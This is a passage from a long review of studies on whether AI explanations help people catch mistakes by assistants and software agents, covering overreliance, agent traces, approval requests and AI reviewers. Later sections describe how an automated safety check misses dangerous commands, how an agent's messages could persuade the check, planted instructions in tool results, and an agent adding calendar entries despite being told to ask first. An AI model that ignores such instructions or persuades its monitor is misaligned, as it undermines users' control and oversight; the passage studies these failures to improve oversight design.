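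In the experiment, 99 people recruited online judged three routes each. The researchers gave them a list of prices like the ones above and asked whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios it was, and in the other half the robot had used different weights. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also saw the explanation, with one to three alternatives.

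The paper reports that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be right. That figure is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 7.1, and it makes the effect sound bigger than it was. The fitted model gives these chances of a correct answer for a typical person and scenario:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was the best one | 68% | 89% |
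| A better route existed | 44% | 75% |

People with explanations were 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely to be right as people without them, a large improvement. When a better route existed, people without explanations did worse than chance. According to Garlan's slides, they tended to agree with the robot, and by the fitted model they would approve 56% of the bad routes. They were also about as confident in their answers about bad routes as about good ones.

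The results also give rough values for d and f in the earlier sum. The explanation made people 31 percentage points more likely to reject a bad route, which is d. It made them 21 points less likely to reject a good one, from 32% to 11%, so f was negative. Unlike the explanations in the purchasing example, these reduced both kinds of mistake.

The study conditions favoured the explanation. The participants had passed a test on the method, could use a calculator, and knew the exact penalty for every collision, whereas few people could put a figure on keeping a robot away from their office door. Half of the scenarios contained a bad route, far more than anyone would accept from a working robot, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop doing the calculations. The alternatives also came from the robot's own estimates, so if it treats a blocked corridor as clear, its explanation will contain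 the same error.

The robot also presented its plan before it set off. A supervisor with 30 seconds to keep a drone away from a helicopter can't work out how three other routes would score, but could do so before take-off and correct the drone's weights.

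## Whether an explanation makes people check or merely trust

The people who judged a robot's delivery route were better at approving good routes and rejecting bad ones when they saw an explanation. That result is unusual, because in many experiments on advice from AI, explanations led people to accept more of the advice whether it was right or wrong. Accepting a wrong decision is called overreliance, and an explanation that increases it makes a supervisor worse at the job.

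The standard earlier evidence is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beer or of books were positive, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. In most conditions, an AI suggested an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words in a review that supported the AI's answer or, for the law school questions, a short argument for that answer. Each condition had about 100 people.

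The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions right, close to what people managed alone. Earlier experiments had often used an AI that was far better than its users. In one of them, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, while the AI alone managed 87%. Anything that makes people follow such an AI will raise their scores, so an explanation can seem useful even if it only persuades people to agree with the AI.

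When the AI's accuracy was closer to people's own, explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people got 88% right with highlights and 89% with only the AI's answer and its confidence (p = 0.24). On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations handwritten by a researcher did no better.

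Book reviews were a partial exception, because people who saw explanations did 5% better there when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could have spotted those mistakes unaided. Participants also found out after every review whether they were right, so they could learn to rely on the AI less. One participant wrote that they stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers.

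Later research has found small gains at best. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks with 7,706 participants. Adding an explanation to an AI's advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is less than one point on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it could be due to chance. Haag measured accuracy, which can stay level while people accept more right advice and more wrong advice, so the pooled result doesn't show whether explanations changed overreliance.

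Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The plainest display showed only the AI's overall advice. The richest also showed what the AI had concluded from the photos and the car's specifications, with written explanations. With the richest display, people followed more of the right advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8% for the plainest) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

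Because most of the advice was right, the richest display still helped on balance. It raised the share of advice that people handled correctly from about 62% to 67%, though following all of the advice would have been correct 75% of the time. The display can do net harm when mistakes are expensive. In the purchasing example, shifts of this size would make d negative and turn the $28.50 gain on each $5,000 machine part into a loss of about $4.70.

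People relied on the AI more when they could see that its assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed. Mishra and colleagues had designed the task so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. In ordinary use, agreement between two sources is often a good sign, so the experiment is a harsh test of a reasonable habit. But people did not become more careful when they saw the two assessments disagree.

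### Relying, checking or doing the task alone

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice people may make without being aware of it, not an inevitable weakness of human thinking. Someone who gets advice from an AI can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. The last two options take effort that accepting doesn't, but they make a right answer more likely, so people weigh that effort against what a right answer is worth to them. Few people, for example, send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

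On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking 731 people to find the correct one of four exits in a series of mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

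#### Harder mazes

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the highlighted path. Within each half, some people did easy and medium mazes and the others did hard ones. People who saw only the answer accepted far more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard ones it reduced overreliance and improved overall accuracy.

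#### The same path in words

In the second study, another 170 people got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than the people in the first study who had seen the path highlighted. They did no better than people who had received no explanation, even though the directions contained the same information as the highlighted path.

A small third study instead made mistakes more obvious. On hard mazes, 16 new people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only about 45 chances to do so, so the true rate could still be several percent. The blue path is also an unrealistic explanation, because a system that detected its path had crossed a wall could correct its answer.

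#### Payment

In the fourth study, 114 people did hard mazes and earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they stood to earn more. The highlighted path helped again, this time with new participants. The second and third studies had reused groups from the first, so if the people who saw highlights in the first study happened to be unusually careful, all three results would be too favourable.

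The table gives the main results. The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentage points.

| Mazes | More overreliance with | Than with | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and easy | Answer only, medium mazes | Answer only, easy mazes | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Easy | Answer only | Highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium | Answer only | Highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
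| Hard | Answer only | Highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Medium | Path in words | Highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Hard | Path in words | Highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Hard, with payment | 1 cent per right answer | 50 cents per right answer | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Hard, with payment | Answer only | Highlighted path | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

If the estimates are differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, then 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the path. For example, if people accepted 60% of wrong answers without the path, they would accept 21% with it. Payment would have a smaller effect, changing the odds by a factor of about two and a half.

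#### What people would give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much its 76 participants valued explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. The first offer for the maze with an explanation was 50 credits. The next offer fell to 25 if the participant accepted and rose to 75 if they refused. After five choices, the offer had settled near the point where the participant had no preference between the two. The difference between that offer and 100 credits measured what the explanation was worth to them.

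On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for one described in words (interval 10 to 28). At 10 cents per 100 credits, that is about 2 cents. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5 to 29), but this comparison is harder to interpret because credits on easy mazes were worth half as much.

Oddly, people valued the path more on medium mazes than on easy ones, even though it hadn't reliably reduced overreliance on either. They may have valued it for saving effort, which an explanation can do without preventing any mistakes.

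### When checking is worth the effort

The argument can be written as a condition. Suppose a right answer is worth R to a person and the AI is right with probability q. If the person accepts its advice without looking, they lose (1 − q)R on average. Checking the explanation takes effort E and doing the task alone takes effort A, and suppose that either gives the right answer almost every time. An explanation then reduces overreliance when

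E < (1 − q)R < A

The right-hand side means that without an explanation, the person would have accepted the advice, because doing the task alone was too much work. The left-hand side means that with one, checking is worth the effort.

For example, if a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its advice loses an average of 10 cents compared with always being right. The effort values in this table are invented and also in cents.

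| Maze and explanation | Checking (E) | Doing it alone (A) | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, highlighted path | 2 | 3 | Gets it right with or without the path |
| Hard, highlighted path | 4 | 30 | Checks the path |
| Hard, path in words | 20 | 30 | Accepts the answer |

People don't consciously do this calculation. The first three studies paid no bonus for correct answers, so part of R must be the desire to get things right.

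The condition is harder to meet when the agent is reliable. If the AI in the example were right 98% of the time, accepting its advice would lose only 1 cent on average, and even a highlighted path would not be worth tracing. People would then accept most of the remaining mistakes. This may be partly why supervisors catch fewer problems as machines improve. Higher stakes restore the incentive to check, but only for someone who bears the loss. A 2% risk of wasting $5,000 costs a company $100 on average, which easily justifies a minute of checking, but the employee who approves the order may risk only an awkward conversation.

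Vasconcelos and colleagues use their framework to explain the earlier results. Judging a review took people about 17 seconds, so highlighted words could save them little time. A law school question took about a minute, but following an argument for one of the answers was also hard work. The delivery-route experiment also fits, because users with the explanation only had to do a short sum to compare two routes at known prices. Without it, they would have had to find the better route first.

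The framework explains old results rather easily, though, because nobody measured E and A in those experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted path would help on medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. The framework is hard to prove wrong if researchers can always revise their estimate of a task's difficulty after seeing the results.

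It also doesn't explain why overreliance sometimes rises. An explanation that is too hard to check should leave overreliance unchanged, as the path in words did. But explanations made people accept more wrong answers to the law school questions, and the richer display had the same effect with the used cars. Perhaps a fluent argument can persuade people in a way that a list of turns can't. If so, an explanation in ordinary language reduces overreliance only if it helps people catch more wrong answers than it persuades them to accept.

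People may also differ in how much they mind effort. Psychologists use "need for cognition" to mean how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected it to change the effect of the path on hard mazes, but found no reliable sign that it did. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI's answer was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. People who enjoy thinking may engage more with a bad argument and end up persuaded, but these two results are too little evidence to base a system's design on.

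### From mazes to agents

A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because everything a person needs to check it is on the screen, no expertise is necessary, and a single crossed wall shows that the path is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide explanations this good. They also don't know whether their results hold where mistakes have serious consequences or where a task has no single right answer. Some of their participants enjoyed the mazes, which is less likely with routine work such as approving purchase orders.

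People can't check most of an agent's reasons just by reading them. Suppose the ordering agent writes that it chose a part because it fits the company's machine. To check that, the manager has to find the manual, look up the part and compare the two, which is most of the work of choosing the part. If the agent instead shows the relevant line of the manual next to the supplier's description, the manager can compare them in seconds and easily spot a mismatch. The second explanation is no longer than the first and contains less argument, but it lowers E.

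Bansal and colleagues describe a real model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The explanation showed this rule to medical experts, who already knew enough about asthma to find it implausible and suspected that the model had picked up a misleading pattern.

Longer explanations can raise E. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who were trying to find errors in a language model's written reasoning said it was too long and repetitive, and that its conclusions were hard to connect to the earlier steps. To check a step, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. One wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. These readers had far more information than the people with the mazes, but no easy way to test it.

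An explanation that people can check doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI reached its answer. The highlighted path justifies the answer by showing that the exit is reachable, even if the AI found it another way. Likewise, a manager who compares the manual with the catalogue doesn't need to know how the agent searched for the part. Faithfulness matters more when people can't check the answer and have to judge it by the quality of the reasoning.

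### When the explanation is wrong

People who judge an answer by its reasoning aren't very good at noticing flaws in that reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read a language model's reasoning with errors in it. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more and trusted more also detected fewer errors. They often missed errors of omission, perhaps because readers fill in a missing step without noticing.

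Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who probably couldn't work out the answer themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering. A language model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25, which saw different things alongside the answer:

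| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of its reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

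Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning, and arguments for its answer, persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, which is well within chance because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The full reasoning didn't raise it at all. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so people who saw either one judged somewhat better than those who saw only the answer.

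The study's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations increased false trust.

Arguments for and against did best overall. People who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. This is promising, but the fall of about 7 points in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, showing evidence for the AI's two most likely answers, and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

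The helpfulness ratings are more worrying than the judgements. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the explanations that gave the model's own reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer.

Whether people found the reasoning helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could easily choose the most convincing ones.

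Half of the answers and half of the delivery routes were wrong, so the results may not hold for an agent that is nearly always right.

Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and others that used general-knowledge questions. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, which agrees with the older finding. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation included sources or contained inconsistencies. Both effects fit the maze result, since a source gives readers somewhere to check and an inconsistency is a visible sign that something is wrong.

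Language models also readily produce explanations for bad decisions. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audited a simulated agent that adjusts electricity generation and found that three language models justified the agent's wrong actions in 80% to 95% of cases. However, the prompt invited a justification, each model had only 20 cases, and the study did not test whether human readers would believe the explanations.

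#### A car that reveals its own mistakes

An explanation can also make a sound action look wrong. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 people in a virtual reality driving simulator, where the car drove itself and announced its reasons aloud. In one drive the car gave vague reasons, calling a cyclist a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign". In others it gave detailed reasons, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", which revealed mistakes by the system that identifies what is on the road. The researchers set the error rate at 5% in one detailed drive and 50% in another.

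People felt less safe and more anxious with the higher error rate. They also wanted to take control more than they did with the vague explanations. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report apparently on the same 39 people, compared only the vague drive with the 5% drive. One of the 22 detailed explanations was wrong because the car had mistaken another car for a van, but this didn't affect the driving. Passengers felt about equally safe and anxious in the two drives, but they wanted to take over more in the one with detailed explanations. That drive had both more detail and a mistake, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

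The passengers couldn't take over, so the study measured only whether they wanted to. With working controls, some of them might have interfered with a car that was driving correctly, as Koo's drivers did when they heard only that the car was braking. Passengers could easily check the explanation by looking through the windscreen and seeing that what the car called a van was a car, but they couldn't check whether the mistake mattered. A vehicle that confuses cars with vans may still brake for both, or it may also miss cyclists, and the announcement didn't help passengers tell which.

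Vague explanations avoid this problem by hiding mistakes, including important ones. Someone riding in a car that misidentifies half of what it sees has good reason to be anxious, and might sensibly refuse to ride in it again. Omeiza and colleagues point out that the detailed explanations could help a remote operator recognise when to take control and help developers improve the system's accuracy.

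## Reviewing what software agents have done

A passenger can check a car's announcements by looking out of the window, but someone who asks a software agent to compare ticket prices sees only what the agent displays, unless they visit the same web pages themselves.

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues study this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. One test job was to work out how much a family would save in a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Like many current agents, Magentic-UI shows its user four things:

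| What the user sees | A mistake it could reveal | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, before work starts | The agent intends to take prices from a reseller | One short reading, before there are any results |
| A trace, during the work | The agent can't find the child's price and estimates it | Constant watching, or a long read afterwards |
| A request for approval | The agent is about to pay for the wrong day | A decision whenever the request appears |
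| A final summary | The saving is larger than the price of the passes | A short reading, after the work is done |

No single display makes up for what all the others leave out. The plan can't include the estimated price, because the agent doesn't yet know that the real price will be hard to find. Estimating a price also does no immediate damage, so the agent doesn't ask for approval. The user learns about the estimate from the summary only if the agent mentions it there.

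### Checking the plan

A plan is short, and people read it while it is still easy to change course. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much that helps. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent for six simulated jobs, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed.

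Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans. For the currency job, the agent had put two transactions into one step, but it could carry out only one action per step. The job failed every time when nobody could edit the plan, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit it. Editing also made all three of the good plans worse on average. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time by itself, but only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not the actions.

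Checking actions helped most with the trip, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23%. Over all six jobs, the agent succeeded 54% of the time alone and 56% when people took part in both stages, which also increased their workload.

Taking part did not make people's trust better calibrated either. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still produced the right result in 78% of unsupervised runs. But at least 80% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. They had little reason to doubt it, since "buy euros and sell dollars" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the software allows only one action per step.

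The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Newer agents probably write fewer bad plans, so users would have less to fix and more good plans to spoil by editing. Still, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the plan rejections may come from people who saw the plan and realised that they wanted something else, which is a good reason to show it.

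### Three studies of the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin's team ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first, people gave Magentic-UI three jobs at once and could use everything it displayed. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result:

- One of 9 attempts to order a pizza went wrong. The log listed three items and the participant believed it, but only two were in the basket.
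- Five of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site went wrong, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section.
- Ten of 12 attempts at the aquarium job went wrong. In six of them the agent estimated the youth price. Three people noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

Some people noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and trusted it anyway. Others complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to after missing something.

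#### Three shorter displays

The second study tested three ways to condense the trace. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, imagined coming back to a finished job and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests.

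| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers are each based on about 23 judgements. There were 9 correct verdicts with the flowchart and 15 with the specification, a difference that could be due to chance. Each display also had its own set of jobs, and the flowchart's may have been harder.

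When people accepted a wrong answer, the reason they wrote down most often was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. For the aquarium job, a sensible process is to open the official site, find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of passes. The agent follows these steps whether it reads the youth price or guesses it, so a display of the steps looks the same either way.

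Long jobs make this worse. An agent that takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time makes at least one mistake in about a third of its runs, even if every run follows the same good plan. Approving the plan doesn't catch these mistakes. Still, people felt lost without seeing the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

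#### The final design

In the third study, 12 new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, then a leading model. The new design put the specification beside the full trace and linked the two, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark that it hadn't found the information, and a red cross that it had found that the answer broke the requirement. Each person judged four answers with the new design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

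People who caught a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new design. The team reported its results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference gives 0.66, which the correction lowers to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

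| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time for all verdicts | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small rise in accuracy came from people accepting two more right answers with the new design than with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design.

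The intervals are wide because the groups were small. A study in which 12 people try both designs will usually detect only effects of about 0.9 or more. The interval for catching errors faster includes zero, so the new design may have saved no time. The interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and one such result among nine comparisons could easily arise by chance. The calculation also treats the 26 caught errors as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

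The extra confidence still has a plausible explanation. The researchers wrote the notes by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so the display could show a green tick beside a requirement the agent had not met. An automatic version could easily make the same mistake. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the job themselves, which few people would do for an everyday question. Redoing the job could hide a difference between the designs, and it means 13 out of 24 may be optimistic.

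### Short waits and several agents

Those participants came back to finished work, but people also have to decide what to do while an agent is running. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it search the wrong folder. Most found the trace illegible, and watching it felt like wasted time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, which made it harder to return.

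The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent made without instructions, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas and answers questions without changing the agent's work. Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without, building a small web tool or making short videos. The typical wait was about 75 seconds.

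Participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. Six discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. But their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. A designer who didn't code received notes about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts.

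The study measured attention and opinions, not whether the finished work was better. It lasted one session, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Sidecar's most useful part is probably its list of unrequested decisions. This list serves the same purpose as the list of assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin's participants praised, but the person sees it while they can still stop the agent.

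Sidecar followed a single agent, but four of the participants said they ran several at once. Reviewing several agents soon uses up a person's attention. In the aquarium team's third study, people took nearly four minutes to reach a verdict. A person who spends four minutes on each result can keep four agents busy only if each one works alone for about 12 minutes at a time. If each run lasts 75 seconds, the same person can't keep even two agents busy.

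Experienced users seem to check an agent's work selectively. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. This is sensible if they can tell which steps need checking.

### Requests that nobody reads

Approval requests should help by picking out those moments. Coding agents often ask before running a command, and people nearly always approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, because a careful reader should approve 97 in 100 if 97 are harmless.

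Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed.

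Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. Testers who click without reading get through more requests, which could explain some of the fall over time. But the catch rate is so low that even after a large correction, most dangerous commands would still be approved.

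Independent evidence suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Most respondents were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but worry was not consistently associated with more careful approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so designers shouldn't take it as a sign of growing trust.

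Agents' requests for approval are often poor explanations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script could delete the user's files. Like "the car is braking", the request names the action but leaves out what the person needs to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products now explain why a command is risky, or give a summary that users can expand.

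#### Asking only before irreversible steps

Developers have also cut the number of approval requests that agents make. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%.

Another approach is to save scrutiny for steps that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's automatic mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review, because developers can reverse the edits. An automated check reviews most other actions and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

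In an early test on 10,000 real actions, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, but the sample is small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

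Asking less often is consistent with the earlier calculation, because the loss L from a reversible step is only what it takes to undo it. It also keeps d from falling for the remaining requests, since each needless request makes people less likely to read the next. But the testers who caught only 17% of dangerous commands had seen few requests, so asking less often won't be enough if people can't check each request quickly.

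### Acting first and reporting afterwards

An agent could act without asking for confirmation and then report what it did, which seems harmless if the action was right. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* with 30 people who read logs of an imaginary week with an assistant. In one log, the user tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session at a free time without asking, then reports exactly what it did.

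Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, even though the outcome was correct both times. Trust didn't fully recover when the agent went back to asking. In logs that followed this pattern, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although people rated the agent's last action as appropriate.

The participants had nothing at stake, and the logs made the broken instruction hard to miss, so the fall may be smaller in daily use. The fall also looks like good calibration. An agent that ignores a clear instruction about a calendar might ignore one about money, and an honest report afterwards doesn't change that. People still accepted some initiative. Nearly 98% accepted help that the agent prepared overnight, even if it needed correcting, while only 27% accepted correct help that competed with work they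 were doing.

### AI reviewers

If people can't read every trace, another AI model could. A confident account of the work might persuade that model to accept mistakes, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Beyond Accuracy*.

Researchers gave five AI models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and one of the customer reviews shown always revealed it. They kept the recommendation and reviews the same and changed only the trace, which was missing, short, detailed, or detailed with a claim to have double-checked a requirement. On wrong recommendations, that claim was false.

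Across 4,551 judgements, the AI reviewers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the trace contained. But when the restaurant reviews omitted the restaurants' names, the share of correct recommendations that the AI reviewers rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. With the detailed trace, they could tell correct recommendations from wrong ones about as well as with no trace, but they rejected recommendations on less doubt.

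Much of the problem came from the missing names. A reviewer can't use a complaint about an $80 meal without knowing which restaurant it concerns, and reviewers gave this as the reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. They stopped giving it once the names were added. Wrong rejections still rose with the detail of the trace in three of the models, apparently because each extra claim was one more thing to confirm. They changed little in the other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude. Since these two share a developer, the study can't show why.

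For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, adding the detailed trace would lead reviewers to catch about 7 more bad ones and reject 105 more good ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if missing a bad one is about 15 times as bad as rejecting a good one. The result may not hold for mistakes that are hard to see, because the evidence was always visible. The traces also came from a template, so they included statements that checks had been done, but not the record of calls and results that a real trace can provide.

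That difference affects what an AI reviewer should see. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its automated check reads, so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve something. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. The check did worse on the dangerous actions from real sessions when both were left in. The agent's account of its work may therefore make one reviewer too lenient and another too strict. In both cases, it seems safer to supply the actions, the user's instructions and clearly labelled evidence.

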